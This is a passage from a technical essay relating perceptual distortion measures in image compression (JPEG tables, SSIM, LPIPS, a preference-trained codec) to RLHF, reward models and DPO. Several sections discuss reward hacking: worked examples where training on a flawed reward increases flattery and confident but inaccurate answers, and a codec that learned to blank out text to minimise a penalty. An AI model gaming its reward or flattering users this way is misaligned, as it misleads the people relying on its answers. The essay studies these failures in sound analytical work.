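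The evidence for these choices is uneven. The fourth power matches experiments on how people detect errors spread over an area. Watson took the highest total at the end because the program can then adjust each step separately, which makes the computation much simpler. When Watson and colleagues fitted the contrast masking rule to new measurements, they got an exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.7, which would reduce the masked threshold in the example from 27 to 14. They also found that a strong pattern hides errors at nearby frequencies, which DCTune's rule did not allow for. Adding this effect cut the unexplained variance by 46 per cent. However, all the masking data came from one observer, who was also an author. The researchers excluded four conditions in which a faint pattern made the test pattern easier to see, because they didn't expect this to happen in natural pictures.

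Watson's 1993 evidence that DCTune improved the result was a pair of printed pictures at 0.25 bits per pixel, one made with DCTune and the other with a table based on thresholds alone. Watson (1994) extended the method to colour in *Perceptual optimization of DCT color quantization matrices* and reported that its pictures looked better than those made with the usual JPEG tables at the same bit rates.

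### The four stages of a perceptual measure

DCTune has the structure that Niesen, Shah and Wornell, in *Source Coding with Mismatched Distortion Measures*, describe as typical of perceptual distortion measures for images. Measures for sound and video are similar. In a simplified form, the structure is

ρ(x, y) = ‖[v(x) − v(y)] Wₓ‖ₚʳ

where x is the original and y the reconstruction. The function v converts pixel values into the light that reaches the eye, which is the calibration stage. The matrix Wₓ combines the next two stages: it splits the difference into patterns and weights each one for masking, and the subscript is there because the weights depend on the original. The final stage, pooling, raises the weighted errors to the power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. Some measures then raise the result to a further power r.

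| Stage | What the designer has to choose | What evidence could correct it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration | Display brightness and viewing distance | Measurements of the screens and distances people use |
| Linear transform | The patterns into which to split the picture | Tests of whether people detect errors in different patterns independently |
| Masking | How much each detail hides, and at which frequencies | Threshold experiments with a second pattern present |
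| Pooling | How to add many errors into one number | Viewers' rankings of pictures with concentrated and scattered errors |

A fixed JPEG table corresponds to using this formula with the same weights for every picture, so it doesn't account for how each picture's content masks errors.

The choice of p can change which of two pictures is rated worse. A picture with a single error of 1.5 scores 1.5 for any p. The 16 blocks with an error of 0.6 each score 2.4 when p is 2, which is worse than the single error, but only 1.2 when p is 4, which is better. Niesen and colleagues found p values of 2, 2.4 and 4 in published measures.

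Designers usually tune such parameters until the measure is in "close agreement" with human vision, but Niesen and colleagues object that it isn't clear what this should mean. They propose finding, for each original, the reconstruction on which the measure and human vision disagree most, and making the average of those largest disagreements small. This standard is demanding because a threshold experiment tests only the errors that the researchers chose to show, and an encoder may produce others.

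If the true measure penalises large errors by a higher power than the measure a codec was designed for, a good score on the design measure may guarantee nothing about the true distortion. For instance, a codec that is off by 1,000 at one sample in 1,000 and a codec that is off by a million at one sample in a million both have a mean absolute error of 1, but their mean squared errors are 1,000 and 1,000,000. Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits this gap in a picture, but a good score on the wrong measure can still hide a serious error.

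### Objectives in default settings

The JPEG standard has no default quantization tables. CCITT offered its tables "as examples only" and warned that they might not suit a particular application, but libjpeg, a free and widely used JPEG library, includes them. Debian's *jcparam.c*, a copy of the library's settings file, contains both tables and the rule for scaling them by the quality setting. A setting of 50 uses the quantization steps as printed, 25 doubles them, and 75, the default, halves them. The setting does not measure how the picture looks, so two pictures saved at 75 can have quite different amounts of visible damage.

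The example tables soon became the norm. Ahumada and colleagues were already calling them "the default quantization matrices" in 1993. A guide to the encoder cjpeg in Google's Skia repository warns users to leave the table settings alone unless they know what they are doing. *JPEG quality estimation using simple least squares matching of quantization tables* (2024) explains that some software estimates a file's quality by finding the scaled example table closest to the file's own.

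Default settings can therefore encode an objective without anyone stating it as one. A person who saves a photograph at quality 75 accepts a judgement about which errors matter, made for a particular display and viewing distance, probably without knowing that one was made.

In *Simulated Annealing for JPEG Quantization*, Hopkins, Mitzenmacher and Wagner-Carena searched for quantization tables that improved on the standard one in file size or in FSIM, an automatic measure of similarity between images. At quality 75, their best table made files 41 per cent smaller than the standard table did, with 14 per cent less error by FSIM. Because they used FSIM to choose the table, the reduction in error is weak evidence about what viewers would prefer.

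MozJPEG, Mozilla's JPEG encoder, offers nine sets of tables, including the standard's examples, a flat table with equal steps, two tuned to different automatic measures, and one from a study of dental X-rays. The default is a table that the image-processing researcher Nicolas Robidoux posted on a web forum. Robidoux writes in *Better JPEG quantization tables* that it is a reworked version of a 1992 table based on human vision at one viewing distance, and that it came out close to another table Robidoux had built from scratch and tested by eye.

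When the project began in 2012, Robidoux judged the early tables on an uncalibrated monitor and a laptop, mostly with photographs of buildings and scenery, and wrote that the claimed improvements "could be bunk for multiple reasons". The goal was "good looks" rather than "faithfulness". Robidoux would rather lose detail than see compression artefacts, provided the loss wasn't obvious. That preference is reasonable for holiday photographs but risky for a picture that someone will later examine for evidence.

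RLHF has settings of the same kind, such as β, the weight on the KL penalty. A developer who keeps a software library's default β accepts a judgement about how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model, even if the project's stated objective is only to satisfy human preferences.

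## Where an optimiser puts the error

JPEG's quantisation tables and MP3's masking thresholds steer compression errors towards places where people are unlikely to notice them. More generally, for a given number of bits, the best code under any distortion measure puts its largest errors where the measure penalises them least. If the measure gives no weight to something people care about, the best code will sacrifice it.

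### Weighted reverse water-filling

Suppose a signal consists of several independent components, such as the strengths of different frequency patterns, and the values of each component follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance σᵢ². If the encoder spends no bits on a component, the decoder's best guess is the average value, and the mean squared error equals the variance. Each bit then cuts the error to a quarter, as in the MP3 example. Getting the error down to Dᵢ therefore takes

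rᵢ = ½ log₂(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) bits

A codec can approach this theoretical limit only by encoding many values together. Rounding the values one at a time takes about a quarter of a bit more per value, at least when the rounding steps are small.

The distortion measure is a weighted squared error, w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …, and the encoder has a fixed budget of bits to divide among the components. Spending slightly more on component i lowers the total in proportion to wᵢDᵢ. If wᵢDᵢ is 4 for brightness and 1 for colour, moving a little of the budget from colour to brightness lowers the total. At the optimum no such move helps, so wᵢDᵢ has the same value θ for every component that receives bits:

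Dᵢ = min(θ/wᵢ, σᵢ²)

*An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) calls this solution weighted reverse water-filling, where θ is the water level and is determined by the bit budget. Any component with wᵢσᵢ² below θ gets no bits, so its error equals its variance. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows that when the weights are equal and bits are very scarce, only the component with the largest variance gets any. Requiring the output to look realistic changes the allocation.

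*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) credits a 1968 paper by Sakrison with working out the rate for a weighted squared error. According to *On the Rate Distortion Function of Certain Sources*, Sakrison wanted to preserve fine features of a signal that might disappear if a codec minimised only the energy of the error.

Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026), in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II*, apply the same mathematics to compressing language models. An error in one of a model's parameters matters more when the inputs it multiplies tend to be large, so those parameters should be rounded more finely. They also report that making the error weights available only to the encoder adds at most 0.11 bits per value. For Gaussian signals, at least, this supports MPEG's decision to leave the psychoacoustic model out of the decoder.

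### A measure that ignores one component

Suppose an encoder has 3 bits to divide among three components, A, B and C, each with a variance of 16. The designer's proxy measure gives them weights of 1, ¼ and 0, so it ignores C. The people who will use the signal care about C as much as A, so the true weights are 1, ¼ and 1.

With θ = 1, the formula gives errors of 1 for A, 4 for B and 16 for C. Coding them at these errors takes 2, 1 and 0 bits, which uses up the budget.

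| Allocation | Bits for A, B, C | Errors in A, B, C | Proxy distortion | True distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best by the proxy | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Equal split | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Best by the true weights | 1.33, 0.33, 1.33 | 2.5, 10.1, 2.5 | 5.04 | 7.6 |

Optimising the proxy cuts the proxy distortion from 5 to 2 but doubles the true distortion from 9 to 18. An equal split has much lower true distortion, even though it uses no information about what people care about. The allocation with the lowest true distortion scores worst of the three on the proxy, by a small margin.

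Extra bits don't solve the problem. With 6 bits instead of 3, the optimiser still allocates them all to A and B. The proxy distortion falls eightfold, from 2 to 0.25, but the true distortion only falls from 18 to 16.25. It can never go below 16, because C gets no bits and its error stays at 16. Splitting the 6 bits equally among A, B and C would reduce the true distortion to 2.25.

When bits are scarce, badly underestimating a component's weight can have the same effect as leaving the component out. If the proxy weight for C were 0.01, for example, C would get no bits until the budget exceeded about 5.6 bits.

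The example assumes that the components are independent. If C tended to rise and fall with A, the decoder could also infer something about C from the bits used to encode A. An incomplete measure does less damage when the qualities it omits are correlated with those it includes.

### Omitted attributes in AI objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the same kind of omission outside compression. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. They assume that:

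- the person's utility increases with every attribute
- the attributes compete for limited resources
- each attribute has a lowest possible value
- the robot's objective increases with every attribute it covers, and the robot eventually optimises it fully

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's actions settle into a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

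This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. A second theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. It applies when any sufficiently large change to the world would be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, certain sets of states must be compact. Full optimisation then brings the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition. As the robot keeps raising the same few attributes, each further gain is worth less to the person than the losses it causes in other attributes.

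The paper's example is a content recommender whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the others are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a value of 17.6, and that none can fall below zero. If the recommender shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, its value initially rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so early results would suggest that the objective was a good one. The value then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

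The codec example fits this model if the attributes are the accuracies of A, B and C and the limited resource is the 3 bits. Component C ends up at its lowest possible accuracy, as the first theorem predicts.

The parallel does not hold for the worst case. The error in C stops at 16 because the decoder can always fall back on the average value, and making C any worse would free no more bits. The designer can calculate this limit in advance. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, by contrast, the robot can keep gaining resources by lowering an omitted attribute further. RLHF also has no fallback like the decoder's average value, and a harmful answer can be worse than no answer.

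Increasing the bit budget is also different from optimising harder. With more bits, the code that scores best on the proxy never gets worse under the true weights. The harm in the codec example comes from moving bits away from C within a fixed budget, which corresponds to the robot's behaviour.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as the work proceeds. In one version, the person repeatedly finds the attributes where additional resources would do the most and the least good, and lets the robot trade between those two while holding the rest constant. They prove that this reaches the best possible state if utility and the resource limit are suitably well behaved. In the codec example, the benefit of extra bits is proportional to the true weight times the error. At the proxy's optimum, this product is 1 for A, 1 for B and 16 for C. Trading between A and C reduces the true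 distortion from 18 to 9. Trading between A and B then reduces it to 8, and another trade between A and C reduces it to 7.7, close to the minimum of 7.6. The method works because someone notices the damage to C and knows how much it matters, information that the original proxy lacked.

### How many bits an objective needs

An objective can be a lossy summary of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term "objective compression" for mapping complex human values onto a simpler proxy. It treats this compression as one cause of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective.

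Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to count the bits. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes, and ask how much information about the designer's true preferences the objective has to contain for the result to be safe. Their lower bound is

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ ε)

Here V is the lowest acceptable performance, on a scale where 1 is the best. The number ε is roughly how well the agent would do by maximising an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for luck. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V and ε. Finally, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any one outcome. A small p raises the requirement because identifying one safe outcome is useless if the agent can't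 reach it, so the objective has to rank many alternatives correctly.

If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is only 290 kilobytes, a tenth of the size of Conklin's phone photograph. Marklund and colleagues are much more pessimistic because they expect far more extreme numbers. In their example of an AI agent that maintains software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people's preferences are more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical values, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

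But the paper also shows that, however few bits the designer can supply, some objective within that limit will do better than having no information, as long as a strong enough KL penalty keeps the agent close to its uninformed behaviour. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the penalty must be.

### The exponential form of an optimal code

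The water-filling formula applies to squared error and Gaussian signals. For distortion measures in general, the code that minimises R + λD has the form

P(y|x) = q(y) exp(−λρ(x, y)) / Z(x)

where P(y|x) is the probability that the original x produces the reconstruction y, and q(y) is how often y appears across all originals. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula measures information in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits.) Errors become exponentially rarer as their cost rises, and two reconstructions with the same cost appear in proportion to their overall frequencies.

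This makes it possible to work backwards from a system's errors to the loss function it seems to be minimising. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, did this with data from published experiments in which people identified tastes, colours, consonants, loudness levels and other stimuli. The probability of confusing two stimuli fell almost exactly exponentially as the inferred loss from confusing them rose. That fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sims inferred the losses from the same confusions.

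Two other tests are more independent. In one experiment, participants earned points for identifying the loudness of tones, and in one condition they were penalised more for overestimates than for underestimates. The costs Sims inferred were asymmetric in that condition and roughly symmetric when the penalties were equal. Sims also treated JPEG as a participant in an identification experiment. JPEG's costs are known from its quantisation table, and its confusions between pixel values again fell roughly exponentially with cost.

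### The same formula in RLHF

Written out in the same way, the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y a completion, r the reward and π_ref the starting (or reference) model. *EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation. For a single prompt, it finds the probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero makes log(π/π_ref) equal to r/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

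The two differ in the first factor, because the optimiser chooses q in the codec, while RLHF keeps π_ref fixed. Suppose that for every prompt, the starting model gives a careful answer 90 per cent of the time and a flattering answer 10 per cent of the time. The reward model scores flattery 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. RLHF then multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, which raises its share to at most 45 per cent.

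Now suppose the optimiser can also choose the first factor, as in a codec. Having reached 45 per cent flattery, it makes that the new baseline and applies the multiplier again, which gives 86 per cent, then 98 per cent, and eventually flattery every time. Constant flattery has a rate of zero, because an answer that never varies conveys no information about the prompt. Its KL divergence from the fixed starting model, however, is 3.3 bits. The fixed reference therefore discourages constant flattery, which a limit on rate would allow.

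*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) makes the same link for language models that Gottwald and Braun make for agents in general. If the optimiser can choose the prior over answers, the problem is equivalent to rate-distortion. When the prior is fixed to the reference model, the paper's framework gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) shows that the best prior is the overall frequency of each action, just as q is the overall frequency of each reconstruction.

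Tutunov and colleagues' derivation uses a prior that doesn't depend on the prompt, but a real reference model does depend on it. If the optimiser could choose a separate prior for each prompt, it would set the prior equal to the trained model, the KL divergence would be zero, and nothing would restrain reward maximisation. RLHF therefore differs from a rate-distortion problem by more than a poorly chosen prior q.

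The formula also implies that if two answers to a prompt have the same reward, training doesn't change their relative odds. Ideal RLHF therefore preserves a quality that the reward doesn't measure, unless that quality is correlated with something in the reward, whereas a codec discards a component with zero weight.

Suppose the reward model gives confident answers a higher score whether or not they are accurate. Half of the starting model's answers are confident, and 20 per cent of those are accurate, compared with 80 per cent of the cautious ones, so overall accuracy is 50 per cent. If training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 9, then 90 per cent of answers become confident and accuracy falls to 26 per cent. It can't fall below 20 per cent while all confident answers have the same reward, because training then doesn't change the proportion of them that are accurate. If confident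 and cautious answers had been equally accurate in the starting model, overall accuracy would have stayed at 50 per cent.

Lowering β gives the reward more influence relative to the starting model, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking. Real training also only approximates the formula, so a quality the reward doesn't measure may change in ways the formula rules out.

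### Performance shortfall as distortion

RLHF has no original to reproduce, but a distortion measure doesn't have to compare a copy with an original. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, define distortion by the consequences of a decision. They consider an agent that has to learn about an unknown environment by acting in it. The environment takes the place of the original, and the agent's chosen action takes the place of the reconstruction. The distortion is the squared shortfall in expected reward compared with the best action:

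ρ = (reward of the best action − reward of the chosen action)²

The rate is the amount of information about the environment that the agent needs to choose its action. Suppose there are 256 slot machines, each equally likely to be the best. Identifying the best one takes 8 bits, but 4 bits are enough if any of the top 16 would do. An agent with limited time might prefer the easier target, especially if the top machines pay almost the same.

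The measure penalises some errors more than others. If three machines pay 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 on average, choosing the one that pays 0.89 has a distortion of 0.0001, while choosing the one that pays 0.20 has a distortion of 0.49. The agent can therefore use its trials to rule out the third machine without determining which of the first two is better.

Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm recalculates its target before each action. It draws possible environments from the agent's current beliefs and finds the best trade-off between information and shortfall, using the exponential formula and updating q at each step. They tested it on sets of up to 250 simulated slot machines. With very little weight on shortfall, the agent acted almost at random, and with a very large weight it behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one plausible environment and takes the best action for it.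 At some weights in between, the agent found the best machine with less total loss than Thompson sampling.

They squared the shortfall because this suited their proofs, and they left open whether another function would work better in practice. Squaring penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones with the same total, as a higher pooling exponent does in an image measure.

In these experiments the agent's reward came directly from the slot machines, so the shortfall was a real loss on the task. If a developer used a reward model's score instead, the agent would minimise its shortfall on a proxy. Learning anything that affected only the qualities missing from the score would not reduce that shortfall, just as the encoder in the worked example gained nothing by allocating bits to C.

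## Learning a distortion measure from human judgements

The masking thresholds in MP3 and the example tables in JPEG came from experiments on barely perceptible errors, and engineers then decided how to build a measure from them. Another method is to show people pairs of results, record which one they choose, and fit the measure to their choices. Image researchers and language model developers both do this, with nearly the same mathematics.

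### Structural similarity

Squared error and DCTune both start from the difference between the original and the reconstruction. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) doubted that a visible difference is the same as a loss of quality. A picture that is slightly too bright differs visibly from the original, but few people would object to it. Threshold experiments also use test patterns much simpler than photographs, and they measure barely visible errors, while the errors in a heavily compressed picture are much more visible.

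Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the two pictures one small window at a time:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window and σ² is its variance, which represents contrast. The covariance σₓᵧ is high when the two windows are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values near zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole picture is the average over all windows.

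Suppose a window has an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Three kinds of damage with the same squared error get very different scores:

| Damage | Mean squared error | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every pixel 14.5 brighter | 210 | 0.99 |
| Random noise added | 210 | 0.80 |
| Texture faded to 28 per cent of its contrast | 210 | 0.57 |

Wang and colleagues made the same point by distorting a photograph of boats in several ways, each with a squared error of 210. The brightened version scored 0.99 and the blurred one 0.71. They argued that a viewer could recover nearly everything in the brightened picture by darkening it again, whereas blurring permanently destroys detail.

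Wang and colleagues chose the SSIM formula themselves, weighting brightness, contrast and pattern equally and giving the constants values they called "somewhat arbitrary". They used human judgements only to test it, on 344 compressed pictures that viewers, mostly male college students, had rated on a scale from bad to excellent. SSIM predicted these ratings better than squared error and two other measures did.

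### LPIPS and the BAPPS comparisons

SSIM compares pixels at matching positions, so it copes badly with small shifts and warps. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared pictures by their effect on a neural network instead. A network trained to recognise objects turns a picture into several layers of numbers, called features, which respond to patterns in it. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how far apart the features of two pictures are:

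d(x, x₀) = Σₗ average over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(x₀))‖²

The sum runs over the layers l, and fₗ contains the features at each position, scaled to a standard length. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature's difference by its weight in wₗ. The distance is small when the network computes similar features for both pictures, even if their pixels differ. Distances of this kind tend to penalise blur more heavily than SSIM does.

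The weights come from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in a dataset called BAPPS, mostly by showing online workers a patch of a photograph and two damaged versions and asking which version was closer to the original. The workers took about three seconds per answer. The damage included noise, blur, warping, JPEG compression and the output of neural networks.

To fit the weights, a small extra network takes the two distances and predicts the probability that a person will choose each version. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the version the person chose, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The weights can't be negative, since a larger difference in a feature should never make two pictures count as more alike.

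People often disagree about these comparisons, so a perfect score is impossible. If four people out of five choose the first version, a measure that also chooses it gets 80 per cent. A person who chooses it with a probability of 0.8 gets 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, on average. Over the whole test set, the results were:

| Measure | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- |
| Squared error | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
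| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| Network trained to solve image puzzles | 68.1% |
| AlexNet, trained to recognise objects | 68.9% |
| LPIPS, using AlexNet with fitted feature weights | 69.8% |
| One person | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement over squared error came from features the networks had learned for other purposes. Fitting the feature weights to human judgements added only about one percentage point.

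Zhang and colleagues also trained all of AlexNet on the judgements. Agreement rose from 76.8 to 80.6 per cent on artificial damage of the kinds used in training, close to a person's 82.6. But it fell from 65.0 to 64.3 per cent on the output of real image-processing programs, which the measure was meant for, so the improvement didn't carry over.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that features good for recognising things are also good for judging similarity. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later results in which more accurate classifiers gave worse perceptual scores.

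The patches in BAPPS are only 64 by 64 pixels. Zhang and colleagues kept them small partly to limit the influence of high-level meaning on people's answers. The judgements used to fit LPIPS therefore provide little evidence about whether a changed word or face matters more than changed grass.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who described it in 1952. It gives each option a score s and assumes that

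P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Options with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point wins 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A leads B by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, A leads C by 2.20, and the model predicts that A will beat C 90 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared those two. The prediction can fail if people judge A and C by a quality that didn't affect the other comparisons.

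A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged. Developers fit it by minimising

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

averaged over the comparisons. If the model scores the preferred answer 0.5 higher, it predicts the choice with a probability of 62 per cent, and the penalty is 0.47. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the probability is 12 per cent and the penalty 2.13. LPIPS uses the same logarithmic penalty, but with the small extra network in place of σ.

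DPO needs no reward model because, at the optimum of KL-penalised training, the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can put β log(π/π_ref) directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) gives the version for image generators, where the two answers are pictures. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implied reward is then 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a two-thirds probability that a person will choose the preferred answer.

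A Bradley–Terry score measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose 95 per cent of raters prefer a correct answer to one with an obvious spelling mistake, but only 55 per cent prefer it to one with the wrong dose of a medicine, because few of them know the right dose. The spelling mistake then lowers the score by 2.94 points and the wrong dose by 0.20. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly penalises the spelling mistake about 15 times as much.

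### "Which is closer?" and "Which is better?"

In BAPPS, raters see the original and say which of two distorted versions is closer to it. Their answer can depend on which features they attend to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a red circle, which is more similar to a red square if one cares about colour and to a blue circle if one cares about shape. They worried that raters might be choosing what to attend to, so they ran a second experiment. Each person saw a patch for one second, then saw either the same patch or a distorted version, and said whether the two were the same.

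Whether two images are the same is a question with a correct answer, which the experimenter knows. Measures that predicted the forced choices well also tended to predict which pairs people would confuse (the correlation was 0.93). The forced choices therefore reflected something about perception beyond the raters' opinions about similarity.

A rater asked which of two answers is better has no original to compare them with, so the rater has to decide what a good answer would be like as well as which answer comes closer to it. Developers can check some of the facts in an answer, but no same-or-different test exists for tact or the right amount of caution.

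The instructions given to raters therefore matter more for answers than for images. Wang and colleagues note that even with images, a viewer will score the same one differently when given different instructions. Raters in BAPPS can compare against the original image, but people rating answers have to take much of their standard from the guidelines. Two teams that give their raters different guidelines are fitting different measures, even if both call the result human preference.

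### VLIC, a codec trained on preferences

In *VLIC*, Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an image codec much as developers train language models on preferences, but with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model that takes pictures and text as input and replies in text. They chose this approach partly because a codec trained directly on a learned metric can exploit the metric's blind spots.

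VLIC's encoder always produces the same code for a given picture. Its decoder is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the code. Different noise gives a different reconstruction, so the decoder can produce two versions of the same picture for the judge to compare. A variant of DPO for diffusion models then makes the preferred version more likely. Sargent and colleagues first trained the codec for a million steps with conventional losses, including LPIPS, and then for 8,000 steps on preferences.

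The judge compares both reconstructions with the original, describes their flaws, and rates the pair from −5 (the first is much better) to 5 (the second is much better). Its instructions are to "prioritize differences that are semantically important to a human observer" and to treat a change of meaning as worse than a change of texture. A designer can therefore add a priority to this measure by writing a sentence, whereas the priorities in LPIPS come from thousands of quick judgements of small patches.

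Sargent and colleagues compared the judge with people on BAPPS and on 5,401 comparisons of compressed pictures:

| Judge | BAPPS | Compressed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 83.8% |
| LPIPS | 69.6% | 92.3% |
| One person | 74.0% | 72.2% |

On BAPPS, the vision-language model Gemini matched LPIPS without any training on the dataset. On compressed pictures, the kind that the codec produces, LPIPS beat Gemini by a wide margin. Both could beat a single person because these pictures were so similar to their originals that individual raters' answers were noisy.

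The training procedure had three safeguards against bad judgements:

- Gemini rated each pair twice, with the order of the reconstructions reversed the second time, and the two ratings were added.
- It did this with three random seeds, and the majority decided.
- Training used a pair only if LPIPS preferred the same reconstruction.

To find out what Gemini contributed, Sargent and colleagues trained another version of the codec on preferences from LPIPS alone. They asked people which of two compressed pictures was more similar to the original and converted the answers into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. At 0.07 bits per pixel, the version trained with both Gemini and LPIPS scored 858 and the LPIPS-only version scored 838. At 0.21 bits per pixel, the scores were 1112 and 1103.

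These gains are small. A 20-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, and a 9-point lead about 51 per cent. Tripling the number of bits gave a 254-point lead, or about 81 per cent. The human raters also answered a plain question about similarity, so the ratings don't show whether the instruction about meaning had any effect.

Training on preferences at all made a clearer difference. It reduced FD-DINO, which measures how much the statistics of the reconstructions differ from those of real pictures, from 82.3 to 67.8. Training on Gemini's preferences alone gave about the same FD-DINO (67.7) but a larger squared error. Compared with other codecs, VLIC did particularly well on a set of everyday photographs that often contain faces and text, but did worse than the codec PO-ELIC on a set of 30 high-resolution pictures.

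Sargent and colleagues describe a failure in which Gemini compared two nearly identical reconstructions of a mouse and chose the second, citing its whiskers and the colour of its nose. When they reversed the order, Gemini again chose the second image shown, with different but equally specific reasons. Reversing the order is meant to cancel such errors. Agreement with people on BAPPS also rose as they added more seeds, up to a point.

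The other failure came from an experiment with a different reward, which was meant to make text legible. Gemini read the text in the original and in the reconstruction, and the reward penalised the codec for each character that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other. The codec learned to blank out text, because a blank could incur a smaller penalty than a garbled attempt. For a STOP sign, a blank is 4 changes away from the original, while a garbled reconstruction that Gemini reads as nine letters is at least 5 away.

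No other codec trained on preferences seems to have appeared by late 2026, although the method is common for image generators. *D2PO* (2026) calls alignment with human or AI preferences a dominant approach there. By contrast, *CADC* (2026) attributes the blur of learned codecs at very low bit rates to their focus on pixel-level accuracy. *Rate-Adaptive One-Step Diffusion Compression for AIGC Images* (2026) describes the fifth-place entry in a compression challenge scored on fixed metrics. The entry's developers concluded that the most promising improvement would be to change or retrain the part of the codec that aims at fidelity.

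### What comparisons leave undetermined

In the BAPPS results, a network trained on puzzles and one trained to recognise objects match human judgements almost equally often, although they compute different distances. These results give little reason to prefer either network, and the two may give different answers for pictures unlike any in the dataset.

Even infinitely many observations can leave more than one reward possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study which rewards remain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), and point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the comparisons between those answers. It doesn't change the result of RLHF either, because training only shifts probability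 between answers to the same prompt.

Other ambiguities affect which option is best. Suppose people always rank a good outcome above a middling one and a middling one above a bad one. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 300, 2 and 0. With the first set, a guaranteed middling outcome is better than an even chance of good or bad (2 against 1.5), but with the second, the gamble is far better (150 against 2). The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by estimating the gaps between rewards from how often people choose each option, but those gaps then depend on the model's assumption about why people are inconsistent.

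The same problem arises for someone who tries to infer a codec's distortion measure from its behaviour. Rearranging the exponential formula for an optimal code gives

ρ(x, y) = −c log P(x|y) + d₀(x)

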